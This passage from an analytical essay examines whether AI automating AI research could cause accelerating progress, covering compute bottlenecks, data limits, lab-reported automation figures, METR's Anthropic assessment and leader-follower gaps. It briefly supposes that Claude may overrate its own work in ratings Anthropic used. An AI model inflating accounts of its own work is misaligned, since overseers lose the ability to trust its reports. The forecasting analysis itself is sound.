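The first estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell to 0.89. They describe this result as similar, but it is on the other side of the threshold. With equal weights, though, a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 300 times the original effort, which is too high to be a bottleneck in the usual sense.

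All these figures come from companies choosing between people and chips while both were growing. None of those companies faced anything close to a sudden thousandfold increase in labour with a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised experiments to measure σ more directly.

### Whether small experiments can predict large ones

The pessimistic estimate matters only if experiments have to grow along with the best models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to large ones. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a full training run is informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power that one full run would use.

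However, Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind leaves their conclusion unchanged. The company gets a thousand times as many experiments once, and then extra labour runs into the same problem. To keep research accelerating, AI would have to keep improving the extrapolation, so that ever smaller experiments were enough. More efficient algorithms do not solve this either, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the full training run in the same proportion. AI researchers might still find other ways round the problem. Chan and colleagues suggest approaches that rely less on compute, and improvements that need no experiments.

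Some methods, like the transformer, show their full value only with a great deal of compute. Davidson gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only part of its network for each piece of text. In his hypothetical figures, the design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but it makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A researcher who tested it only on the small run might have rejected it.

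Such methods are one reason why estimates of *r* may be too high. Davidson accepts this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) but thinks the effect is small. Suppose a company's new model uses three times as much compute as last year's model, and matching it with last year's methods would have taken ten times as much compute as last year's model used. The company would report a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. If it tested the new methods with last year's compute, the gain might be 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, when compute has grown much less, so the two figures would be closer.

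A modest correction could still move *r* from above 1 to below it. In Davidson's hypothetical example, correcting the efficiency gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would reduce *r* from 1.2 to 0.9. Most real estimates of *r* are close enough to 1 for an error of that size to matter. Davidson wants companies to publish both versions of the calculation.

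### Where better algorithms come from

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. This is strong evidence against the simplest bottleneck argument, that better models always need much bigger training runs.

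But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if companies find better algorithms by running experiments. A company could then keep its final training runs fairly small and use its new chips for research. To outsiders, the progress would seem to come from software alone, but it would slow down if the supply of new chips stopped.

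If Anthropic did this, it could run more and more experiments for each full-sized training run. That would contradict the fixed ratio assumed in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, but it would not show that labour can replace experiments, because the company would have been increasing both.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. The model rules out a software-driven explosion by assumption, so it can't be evidence against one. It does fit the history, in which compute and METR's time horizon have both grown exponentially since 2019. But because the two have grown steadily together, it's hard to tell from that history what would happen to the time horizon if compute stopped growing.

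The same difficulty affects measurements of how much AI is speeding up research now. According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli objects that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them proportionally more compute to test their ideas, and that allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share below half. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

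Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. METR's guess from July closely fits this formula, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2.

Here σ is 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Adding labour can raise research output without limit, but labour counts for less than in the growth law. For progress to keep accelerating on fixed chips after full automation, *r* times 0.55 must be above 1. That means *r*, measured with both labour and compute as research effort, must be above 1.8. Given OpenAI's growth in staff and compute between 2022 and 2025, *r* would reach 1.8 only if software efficiency had improved nearly sevenfold a year. Estimates range from 2.5-fold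 to tenfold, so progress could keep accelerating only if the faster estimates are right. A compute exponent above 0.45 would make the requirement stricter.

### Work that has to happen in order

Adding researchers also doesn't always make a project finish sooner. Suppose a new training method takes ten experiments to get right, each experiment runs for three days, and nobody can design the next one until the previous one has finished. The work takes a month whether the company has a hundred researchers or a million. The extra researchers can pursue other ideas, but the company will presumably have started with its best ones, and many of the rest will overlap.

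The exponent λ in the growth law accounts for some of this. With Stockfish's λ of 0.39, 100 times as many researchers make progress about six times as fast. But if some experiments have to run one after another, progress also has a maximum speed, which the law leaves out. Adding researchers brings the company closer to that maximum but doesn't raise it.

An automated workforce could make better use of the waiting time than people do. While an experiment runs, thousands of AI researchers could go through earlier results, look for mistakes and prepare a response to every likely outcome. The company might then learn more from each experiment and need to run four in a row instead of ten. How much this would help depends on how well labour can replace experiments.

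A three-month training run causes a longer delay. More efficient training can shorten the run, but a company has to choose between saving time and training a better model. If its methods become four times as efficient, it could train an equally good model in about three weeks, spend the full three months on a model that would previously have taken a year, or choose something in between. The loop therefore gets faster only if each generation improves by less than it could have.

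Training an existing model further avoids some of this delay. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this approach can go, and that nobody has direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back an automated company.

### Running short of data

Language models have learned mostly from human-written text. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People can also write demonstrations for a model to imitate, but they may struggle to demonstrate work beyond human ability. In mathematics and programming, companies have avoided both problems by letting models make many attempts, checking the answers automatically, and training on the attempts that worked.

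Better data has been a large part of what people call software progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on every combination. Each recipe included that year's publicly known improvements in architecture and training methods. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and found that six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for six years of better recipes.

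This finding could support either side, because the newer collections improved in two ways. People learned to filter and extract text more cleverly, which is research that AI can do more of, but they also gathered more of the internet, and gains from that will shrink as the unused text runs out. Patel and Han tested only small models and public methods, so they may have missed methods that help at full size or that companies keep secret. Their two gains multiply to about 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than most estimates for frontier models.

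AI research is well suited to learning by trial and error, because an AI agent can change some code, run it and soon see whether training went faster. Experiments on living cells are slower because researchers have to wait for biological processes to run their course. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become superhuman at making AI more efficient, and AI research might accelerate for years, while AI's usefulness in medicine or manufacturing improved much more slowly because of a lack of data.

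## How much AI research is already done by AI

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. Some figures measure use, such as how much code AI writes or how long agents run. Others measure the tasks that agents finish, and a few measure how quickly the company's models are improving.

| Company | Use of AI | Tasks AI completes | Overall pace |
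|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI wrote over 80% of approved code (May) | AI did 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision (August) | About twice the earlier rate, by METR's estimate (October) |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (August) | Agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them (October) | "Meaningfully" faster, with no figure (September) |
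| Google DeepMind | AI wrote 75% of new code across Google | About 12% of code changes needed no human steering or contribution (October) | No significant end-to-end speed-up (October) |

AI use and research output can both rise a great deal without AI progress speeding up. If a researcher leaves ten agents running overnight and spends the next day finding the one good result, use has risen enormously but output has hardly changed. If all the agents' code works but the experiments that need it must wait three weeks for chips, output has risen too, but the models still improve no faster. When OpenAI published its own figures in September, it warned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind those figures.

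### Code and running time

The most commonly quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic this share rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, counting only code that the company approved. At Google, AI generates 75 per cent of new code, which engineers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google's figure was 25 per cent in October 2024.

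These percentages don't show how much code is written in total. If AI writes 80 per cent of a company's code, people may be writing a fifth as much as before, or they may be writing as much as ever while AI adds four times that amount. Anthropic's total has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated that Anthropic's researchers would be more than twice as productive under every standard economic model, assuming that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025. The gain in research can be much smaller than the eightfold increase in code because coding is only part of a researcher's job. For example, if coding and the rest of the job count equally, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other, research output could rise with the square root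 of the amount of code. Eight times the code would then give 2.8 times the research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. The assumption about lines of code is an obvious weakness, because AI can easily write three lines where a person would have written one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures running time instead. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. But this measure counts eight hours spent on a failed attempt the same as eight hours spent on a successful one.

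Spending is a similarly poor measure of research speed. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, but this roughly fourfold rise doesn't mean that research went four times as fast. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

The kinds of work the agents did are more informative than a count of their tokens. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, while high-level planning was still a tiny fraction. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. The drop in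 attendance is modest evidence, but it shows agents removing a real delay.

### Tasks that agents finish

Anthropic's main measure is closer to output. It divides its research and development into 378 categories of work and rates how far its model, Claude, leads the work in each. To lead, Claude must complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. For example, Claude might find the fault in a broken data pipeline, repair it, test the repair, and ask an engineer whether to put it into use. Anthropic weights each category by how much time its staff spend on it. On this measure, Claude led 1 per cent of the work in March and 26 per cent in August.

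The rise may look more sudden than it was. Work counts toward the total only once Claude does most of it, so steady improvement across many kinds of work could push a large number of them past that threshold within a few months. Anthropic also relied partly on ratings that Claude generated, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out. If Claude overrates its own work, those ratings would raise the figure.

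Even if the 26 per cent is right, Amdahl's law implies that the work would go only 1.35 times as fast, well short of double, if AI did that share instantly and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed. The real gain could be much larger because AI also helps people with their share, but Anthropic's measure doesn't include that help.

OpenAI measured how often agents succeed at what researchers ask of them. For its September figures, it used an AI classifier to estimate from records of real requests how long each task would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. The figures exclude cases where the outcome was unclear. By then, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, however, people had stepped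 in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The increases may reflect better agents, researchers learning which tasks to hand over, or both.

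The second explanation could matter a great deal, because success varies so much with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task, and the success rate for each stayed the same. If monitoring went from a tenth of the tasks to four-tenths, overall success would rise from 30 to 47 per cent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix did change. That probably doesn't account for the whole rise from 23 to 46 per cent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different mixes of tasks.

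The low score for serving code counts against the idea of a software-driven intelligence explosion. This code helps determine how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, and in Tadepalli's model the cost of running them is likely to be the tighter limit on acceleration. The score also fits poorly with Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. However, a 25 per cent success rate may still be valuable if failed attempts use few resources and a single success saves a lot of compute.

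### Ideas and whole research questions

Agents seem to contribute less to ideas than to execution, though this is changing. OpenAI interviewed its researchers about where the ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people with all the ideas in the sample. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the main training run. They still complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", but one researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. Interviews are a poor way to divide credit, since a researcher may not remember whether an agent first suggested an idea, but the difference between the two models is notable.

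The "shadow evaluations" of 2026 tested whether AI agents could answer a whole research question, which is harder than finishing a task that a researcher has already narrowed down. Agents attempted the questions behind unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote them graded the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers from their training data. The graders had already worked through the questions themselves, so they knew where the difficulties lay.

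One weakness of this design is that someone had already decided each question was worth a paper, so the agents skipped one of the hardest parts of research. Another is that an author who knows one good answer may grade a different approach too harshly or a familiar one too generously. Even a good grade would show only that an agent can complete a research project. The effect on the pace of research depends on what a company does with thousands of such projects and whether it has the chips to follow them up.

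Other tests give mixed results. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, but they note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Anthropic describes a benchmark on which AI systems must reproduce the results of published work. The systems' scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. But Anthropic also says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

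### From productivity to pace

Even if a company knew exactly how much more productive AI had made its researchers, it would still have to work out the effect on overall progress, and estimates of that effect vary widely. Anthropic estimated that to double the pace of overall progress, staff would need a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, takes the observed gain to be about fourfold, so Anthropic's estimate would require a gain of about fortyfold. Redwood guesses that making researchers' labour five times as fast would be enough. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times, and METR guessed 3.5 in July.

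The disagreement matters even for productivity gains that companies have already reported. If each estimated relation between productivity and progress has the same form for smaller gains, then with a fourfold increase in productivity, progress would be 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate, 1.8 times by Redwood's and 2.2 times by METR's.

The productivity figures are also shaky. In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. This is a version of the test Yudkowsky proposed for Intel, which was to ask how much the work would suffer without the latest tools. If 60 per cent of a team with agents can do as much as the full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In Greenblatt's formula, where labour has an exponent of 0.55, that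 would speed up software progress by about a third.

But the choice was hypothetical, since nobody had to give up any colleagues. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own earlier research, which found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

As AI produces more research, there is also more to check. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Many of the results came with formal versions that a computer can check, which makes errors much easier to find. AI research often can't be checked this way, because the only sure way to learn whether a new method works in a very large model is to train one.

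Faster discovery in one area may also fail to speed up work in the areas around it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes work by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who used a simple model at trivial cost to improve on the best known answers to all five optimisation problems they attempted. METR would have expected such methods to speed up overall progress significantly, and was puzzled in August that they had not. One explanation it considered is that people spend very different amounts on running AI in different fields.

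In August, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Use of Codex grew as this number rose, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown significantly.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR has made the most direct attempt to measure the pace of AI progress from inside a company. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, held about fifteen interviews with employees, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

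METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR judges overall that the pace has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. An index also has no natural unit, so a point gained this year may not represent the same amount of progress as a point gained in 2024.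 Yudkowsky raised this sort of difficulty when he asked what anyone would put on the vertical axis.

News reports left out some of these limits. An Associated Press story, carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), described Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers capabilities on well-specified tasks, but progress on vaguer work, such as choosing a research direction, could have been slower.

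Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about the speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public report in August described a significant speed-up, but less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

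These small differences around two mattered in practice because companies set thresholds for when automated research calls for stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

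Estimates differ on how much of the speed-up came from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and METR is right that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half after accounting for researchers' extra compute, AI alone would have made it less than 1.5 times as fast. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

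A new kind of model can change the pace of progress too. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have produced that acceleration without any help from AI. Faster progress also doesn't mean that it will keep accelerating, and Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for sustained acceleration.

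### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and investment in the organisation.

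In an interview with the *Financial Times* on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to give a different account. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps the company's researchers design architectures, adjust settings, generate training data and find faults in new models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

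AI can contribute a large part of each improvement without making improvements come faster. New ideas get harder to find, so a company has to keep increasing its research effort to maintain the same pace. Companies used to do this mostly by hiring people and buying chips. If AI now supplies much of the increase, it is a major factor in every gain, and it keeps steady a trend that would otherwise have slowed.

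Timing might also explain part of the difference, because AI may have helped more with the later models. Argon was the first of four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu was talking about the whole series. But five weeks is a very short time for the underlying pace to change, and four releases do not necessarily mean four rounds of research. The models offer different balances of speed and depth, and a company can make several such versions from much the same work. Epoch AI prepares its data so that a cluster of releases does not look like faster progress.

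The October report is better evidence on pace because it compares AI's effect with a record of capabilities over time, while the interview gives no figure for how much faster things have become. Each statement also suited its setting, since a company has reason to reassure people in a safety report and its head has reason to impress them in an interview. Google could settle much of the matter by publishing the same index for the months since October. If the index has risen faster since then, the pace has changed. Otherwise, Kavukcuoglu was probably describing a change in how Google does its research, not in its speed.

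### What AI researchers expected

Most of these figures would have been hard to guess a year earlier. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

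Seventeen interviewees described much the same path. AI would first help people program faster, then handle pieces of research under human direction, and finally run complete cycles of research by itself. By that description, the leading companies spent 2026 mostly in the middle stage. Four interviewees measured progress by the length of the tasks AI can do, and expected it to grow from an hour or two to more than 40 hours. METR has since found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests can measure.

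They disagreed about what would happen after that, with university researchers more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. It is hard to know which group to trust more. Company researchers see systems and results that outsiders don't, but people who expect AI to improve explosively may be more likely to take a job at such a company.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees in Field and colleagues' study named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A year later, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling on companies to slow down, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). The interviewees were not a representative sample of the field, however. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through recommendations or through papers and workshops on closely related subjects. People who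 thought the subject was a distraction would also have had little reason to spend an hour discussing it.

Many of those interviewed also expected the public to see less of the most capable systems. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could do a meaningful part of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and four expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal, which came up in twelve interviews, was that a release would help competitors. The shortage of compute came up in ten, since chips that serve customers can't also do research. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Companies' need for revenue and investment, a reason to release the models, also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assumed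 because holding a model back is so expensive.

If the majority is right, outsiders will depend more and more on what the companies choose to disclose. Competition can give companies a reason to withhold information. Anthropic, for example, told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

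## Whether a small lead grows or is lost

Redacting a report protects Anthropic only if its rivals are close enough to use what it leaves out. There are two ways to measure how close they are. The time lead is how many months a rival needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability ratio is how many times better the leader's system is than the rival's at the same time. Faster progress raises the ratio but does not by itself lengthen the time lead.

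### The same four months at a faster pace

Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one four months behind the other. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, it grows about 1.8-fold in four months, so the leader's system is always about 1.8 times as efficient as the follower's. Now suppose automated research makes progress ten times as fast. The follower still reaches each level four months after the leader, but four months now bring as much progress as 40 months did, so the leader's system is about 390 times as efficient.

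For two projects that have both settled into a steady pace, the formula is:

*capability ratio = G^(s × m / 12)*

Here *G* is the factor by which efficiency grows in a year at today's pace, *s* is the speed-up, and *m* is the time lead in months.

| Yearly growth at today's pace | Time lead | Ratio at today's pace | Ratio at twice the pace | Ratio at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 21 |
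| 6-fold | 1 month | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| 6-fold | 4 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 390 |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 2.8 | 8.1 | 35,000 |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2,200 |

These figures are only illustrations. The table covers the range of recent estimates of yearly growth, but nobody knows whether progress will ever be ten times as fast. Because growth compounds, an error in the growth estimate that hardly matters at today's pace can change the answer a hundredfold at ten times that pace.

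"Ten times as fast" is also ambiguous. It can mean that efficiency grows by ten times the usual factor each year, or that ten years of growth happen in one. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that each company makes its methods about four times as efficient every year. In the essay's most extreme case, ten times as many researchers raise this to 40-fold a year, and a company with a four-month lead has methods 3.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency instead quadrupled ten times in a year, it would grow about a million-fold, and the same lead would make the company's methods about 100 times as efficient as its rival's. The essay calls even the 40-fold case unlikely. In its more cautious cases, efficiency grows 8-fold or 4.8-fold a year, and the leader's methods are 2 or 1.7 times as efficient.

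A ratio of 390 means that the leader can do the same work with a 390th of the chips, or run 390 times as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips. It does not mean that the leader's system is 390 times as intelligent. A rival with twice as many chips can match the leader's workforce when the ratio is 1.8, but extra chips are very unlikely to be enough when it is 390.

The ratio would also take time to grow, if it grows at all. In the earlier example of the growth law, software is doubling once a year when the leader fully automates its research. The leader's system is then 1.26 times as efficient as that of a follower four months behind on the same path. If *r* is 1.2, the ratio reaches 2 after five years and 110 after seven. If *r* is 0.8, growth slows and the ratio shrinks to 1.13 after seven years. If both projects approach the same ceiling, the ratio falls towards 1 and the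 four-month lead gives very little advantage.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which includes the belief that any lead will become permanent. On this view, once AI does the research, the pace depends only on how good the best available AI is at research, so any gap "could only grow over time". But if each project's pace depends only on the level of its own AI, the follower will move as fast as the leader did at the same level. The follower then stays the same amount of time behind, although the gap in capability grows if progress is accelerating.

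### What lengthens a time lead

To lengthen its time lead, a project has to make the same progress in less time than its rival will take. The most obvious way to do this is with more compute. Suppose two companies start at the same point, and one has enough extra chips to do research twice as fast as the other at every stage. After a year, it is where its rival will be after two years, a lead of twelve months. If its research is only 20 per cent faster, it gains 2.4 months a year. This result holds whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

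In Greenblatt's formula, progress depends on both labour and compute. If AI does all the labour, a company with twice the chips could have twice as much of both, and it would then progress twice as fast. Experiments that have to run one after another would reduce this advantage. The profits from a lead can also pay for more chips, which can extend the lead. Cunningham and colleagues model a similar loop for the whole economy.

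A company can also pull ahead by putting improvements to use sooner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a delay much like Ord's generation time. The delay matters little when research is slow, but it limits how quickly gains can compound when research is very fast. If two companies get the same benefit from each improvement, but one takes three months to build it into a new system and the other takes six, gains can compound up to twice as fast at the first company.

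Keeping its best models for internal research widens the leader's lead if a rival was relying on the leader's models or published methods. Suppose a rival has been keeping pace but gets a third of its progress this way. Without that help, it needs 18 months to do what the leader does in 12, so it falls another six months behind for each year of the leader's progress. A rival that gets no outside help will have an equally good private model when it reaches the same level, so the time lead stays the same. Keeping models internal also lets the leader move chips from serving customers to research.

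A company that withholds a model gives up feedback from users as well as income. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay on the prospects of open-weight developers, suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training them directly on this feedback, and calls this the "first clear technical area" that such companies can dominate. A company that keeps its best model private gets feedback on it only from its own staff. That may be enough for AI research, since the staff are researchers, but it would be a poor guide to medicine or law.

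### How rivals catch up

A follower has an easier job than the leader had, because it can skip ideas that failed. Hanson's argument about copying depends on this. AI companies can copy one another because they read one another's papers, use the same software and hire from the same small group of people. *On Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that companies routinely offer top staff pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who changes jobs can tell a new employer which of a hundred plausible methods worked, without taking any files.

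Theft could close a gap more suddenly. A rival that stole a model's parameters would have the model immediately, even without knowing how to make one, but would still need enough chips to run it. The rival would not get the leader's later improvements. If efficiency normally grows sixfold a year and research is going ten times as fast, a month-old copy is 4.5 times less efficient than the leader's current system.

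In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce good answers from scratch, but a developer can distil only a model it has access to. If the leader uses a model privately for three months before selling it, and a rival needs two more months to collect outputs and train on them, distillation alone leaves the rival at least five months behind.

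Distillation is also hard to stop while several companies sell similar models. After OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder for Chinese developers to train on their models' answers, Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, reportedly started using models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). How well a company can protect its lead therefore depends partly on how carefully its closest rivals guard their models.

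If research becomes ten times as fast but copying still takes four months, the ratio between leader and follower rises from 1.8 to 390. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the follower is only twelve days behind and the ratio stays at 1.8. AI could speed up much of the copying, because it can read papers, reproduce experiments and reconstruct a method from a few hints. It can do much less to shorten a lawsuit over a departing employee or the wait for a rival to put its model on sale.

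Copying can also speed up the field as a whole. Burtsev calculates a number much like Yudkowsky's *k*, which must also be above 1 for gains to build on themselves. If it is 0.7 for each of two companies working alone, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 1.1. Progress then accelerates, which neither company could have achieved alone.

If ideas flow only from the leader to the follower, the follower benefits, but the number for the pair stays at 0.7 because the leader gets nothing back. So a company that learns a lot from its rivals might slow itself down by ending the exchange, while one that learns almost nothing from them can become secretive and lose little. Burtsev's result describes small improvements around an existing trend, and nobody has measured these numbers for real companies.

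### How far behind open-weight models are

Most public measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI did this with its capabilities index in October 2025 and again in May 2026. Its page of later findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a test in which models had to understand photographs of furniture assembly.

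Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate for hacking, as does a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks AI can do. The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

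| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capabilities | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capabilities | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Semafor | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
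| December 2026 | Raschka | General capabilities | 3 months for the best Chinese model, 6 for the best American one |

The estimates depend partly on when they were made. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed. Lags at release show no clear trend. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December.

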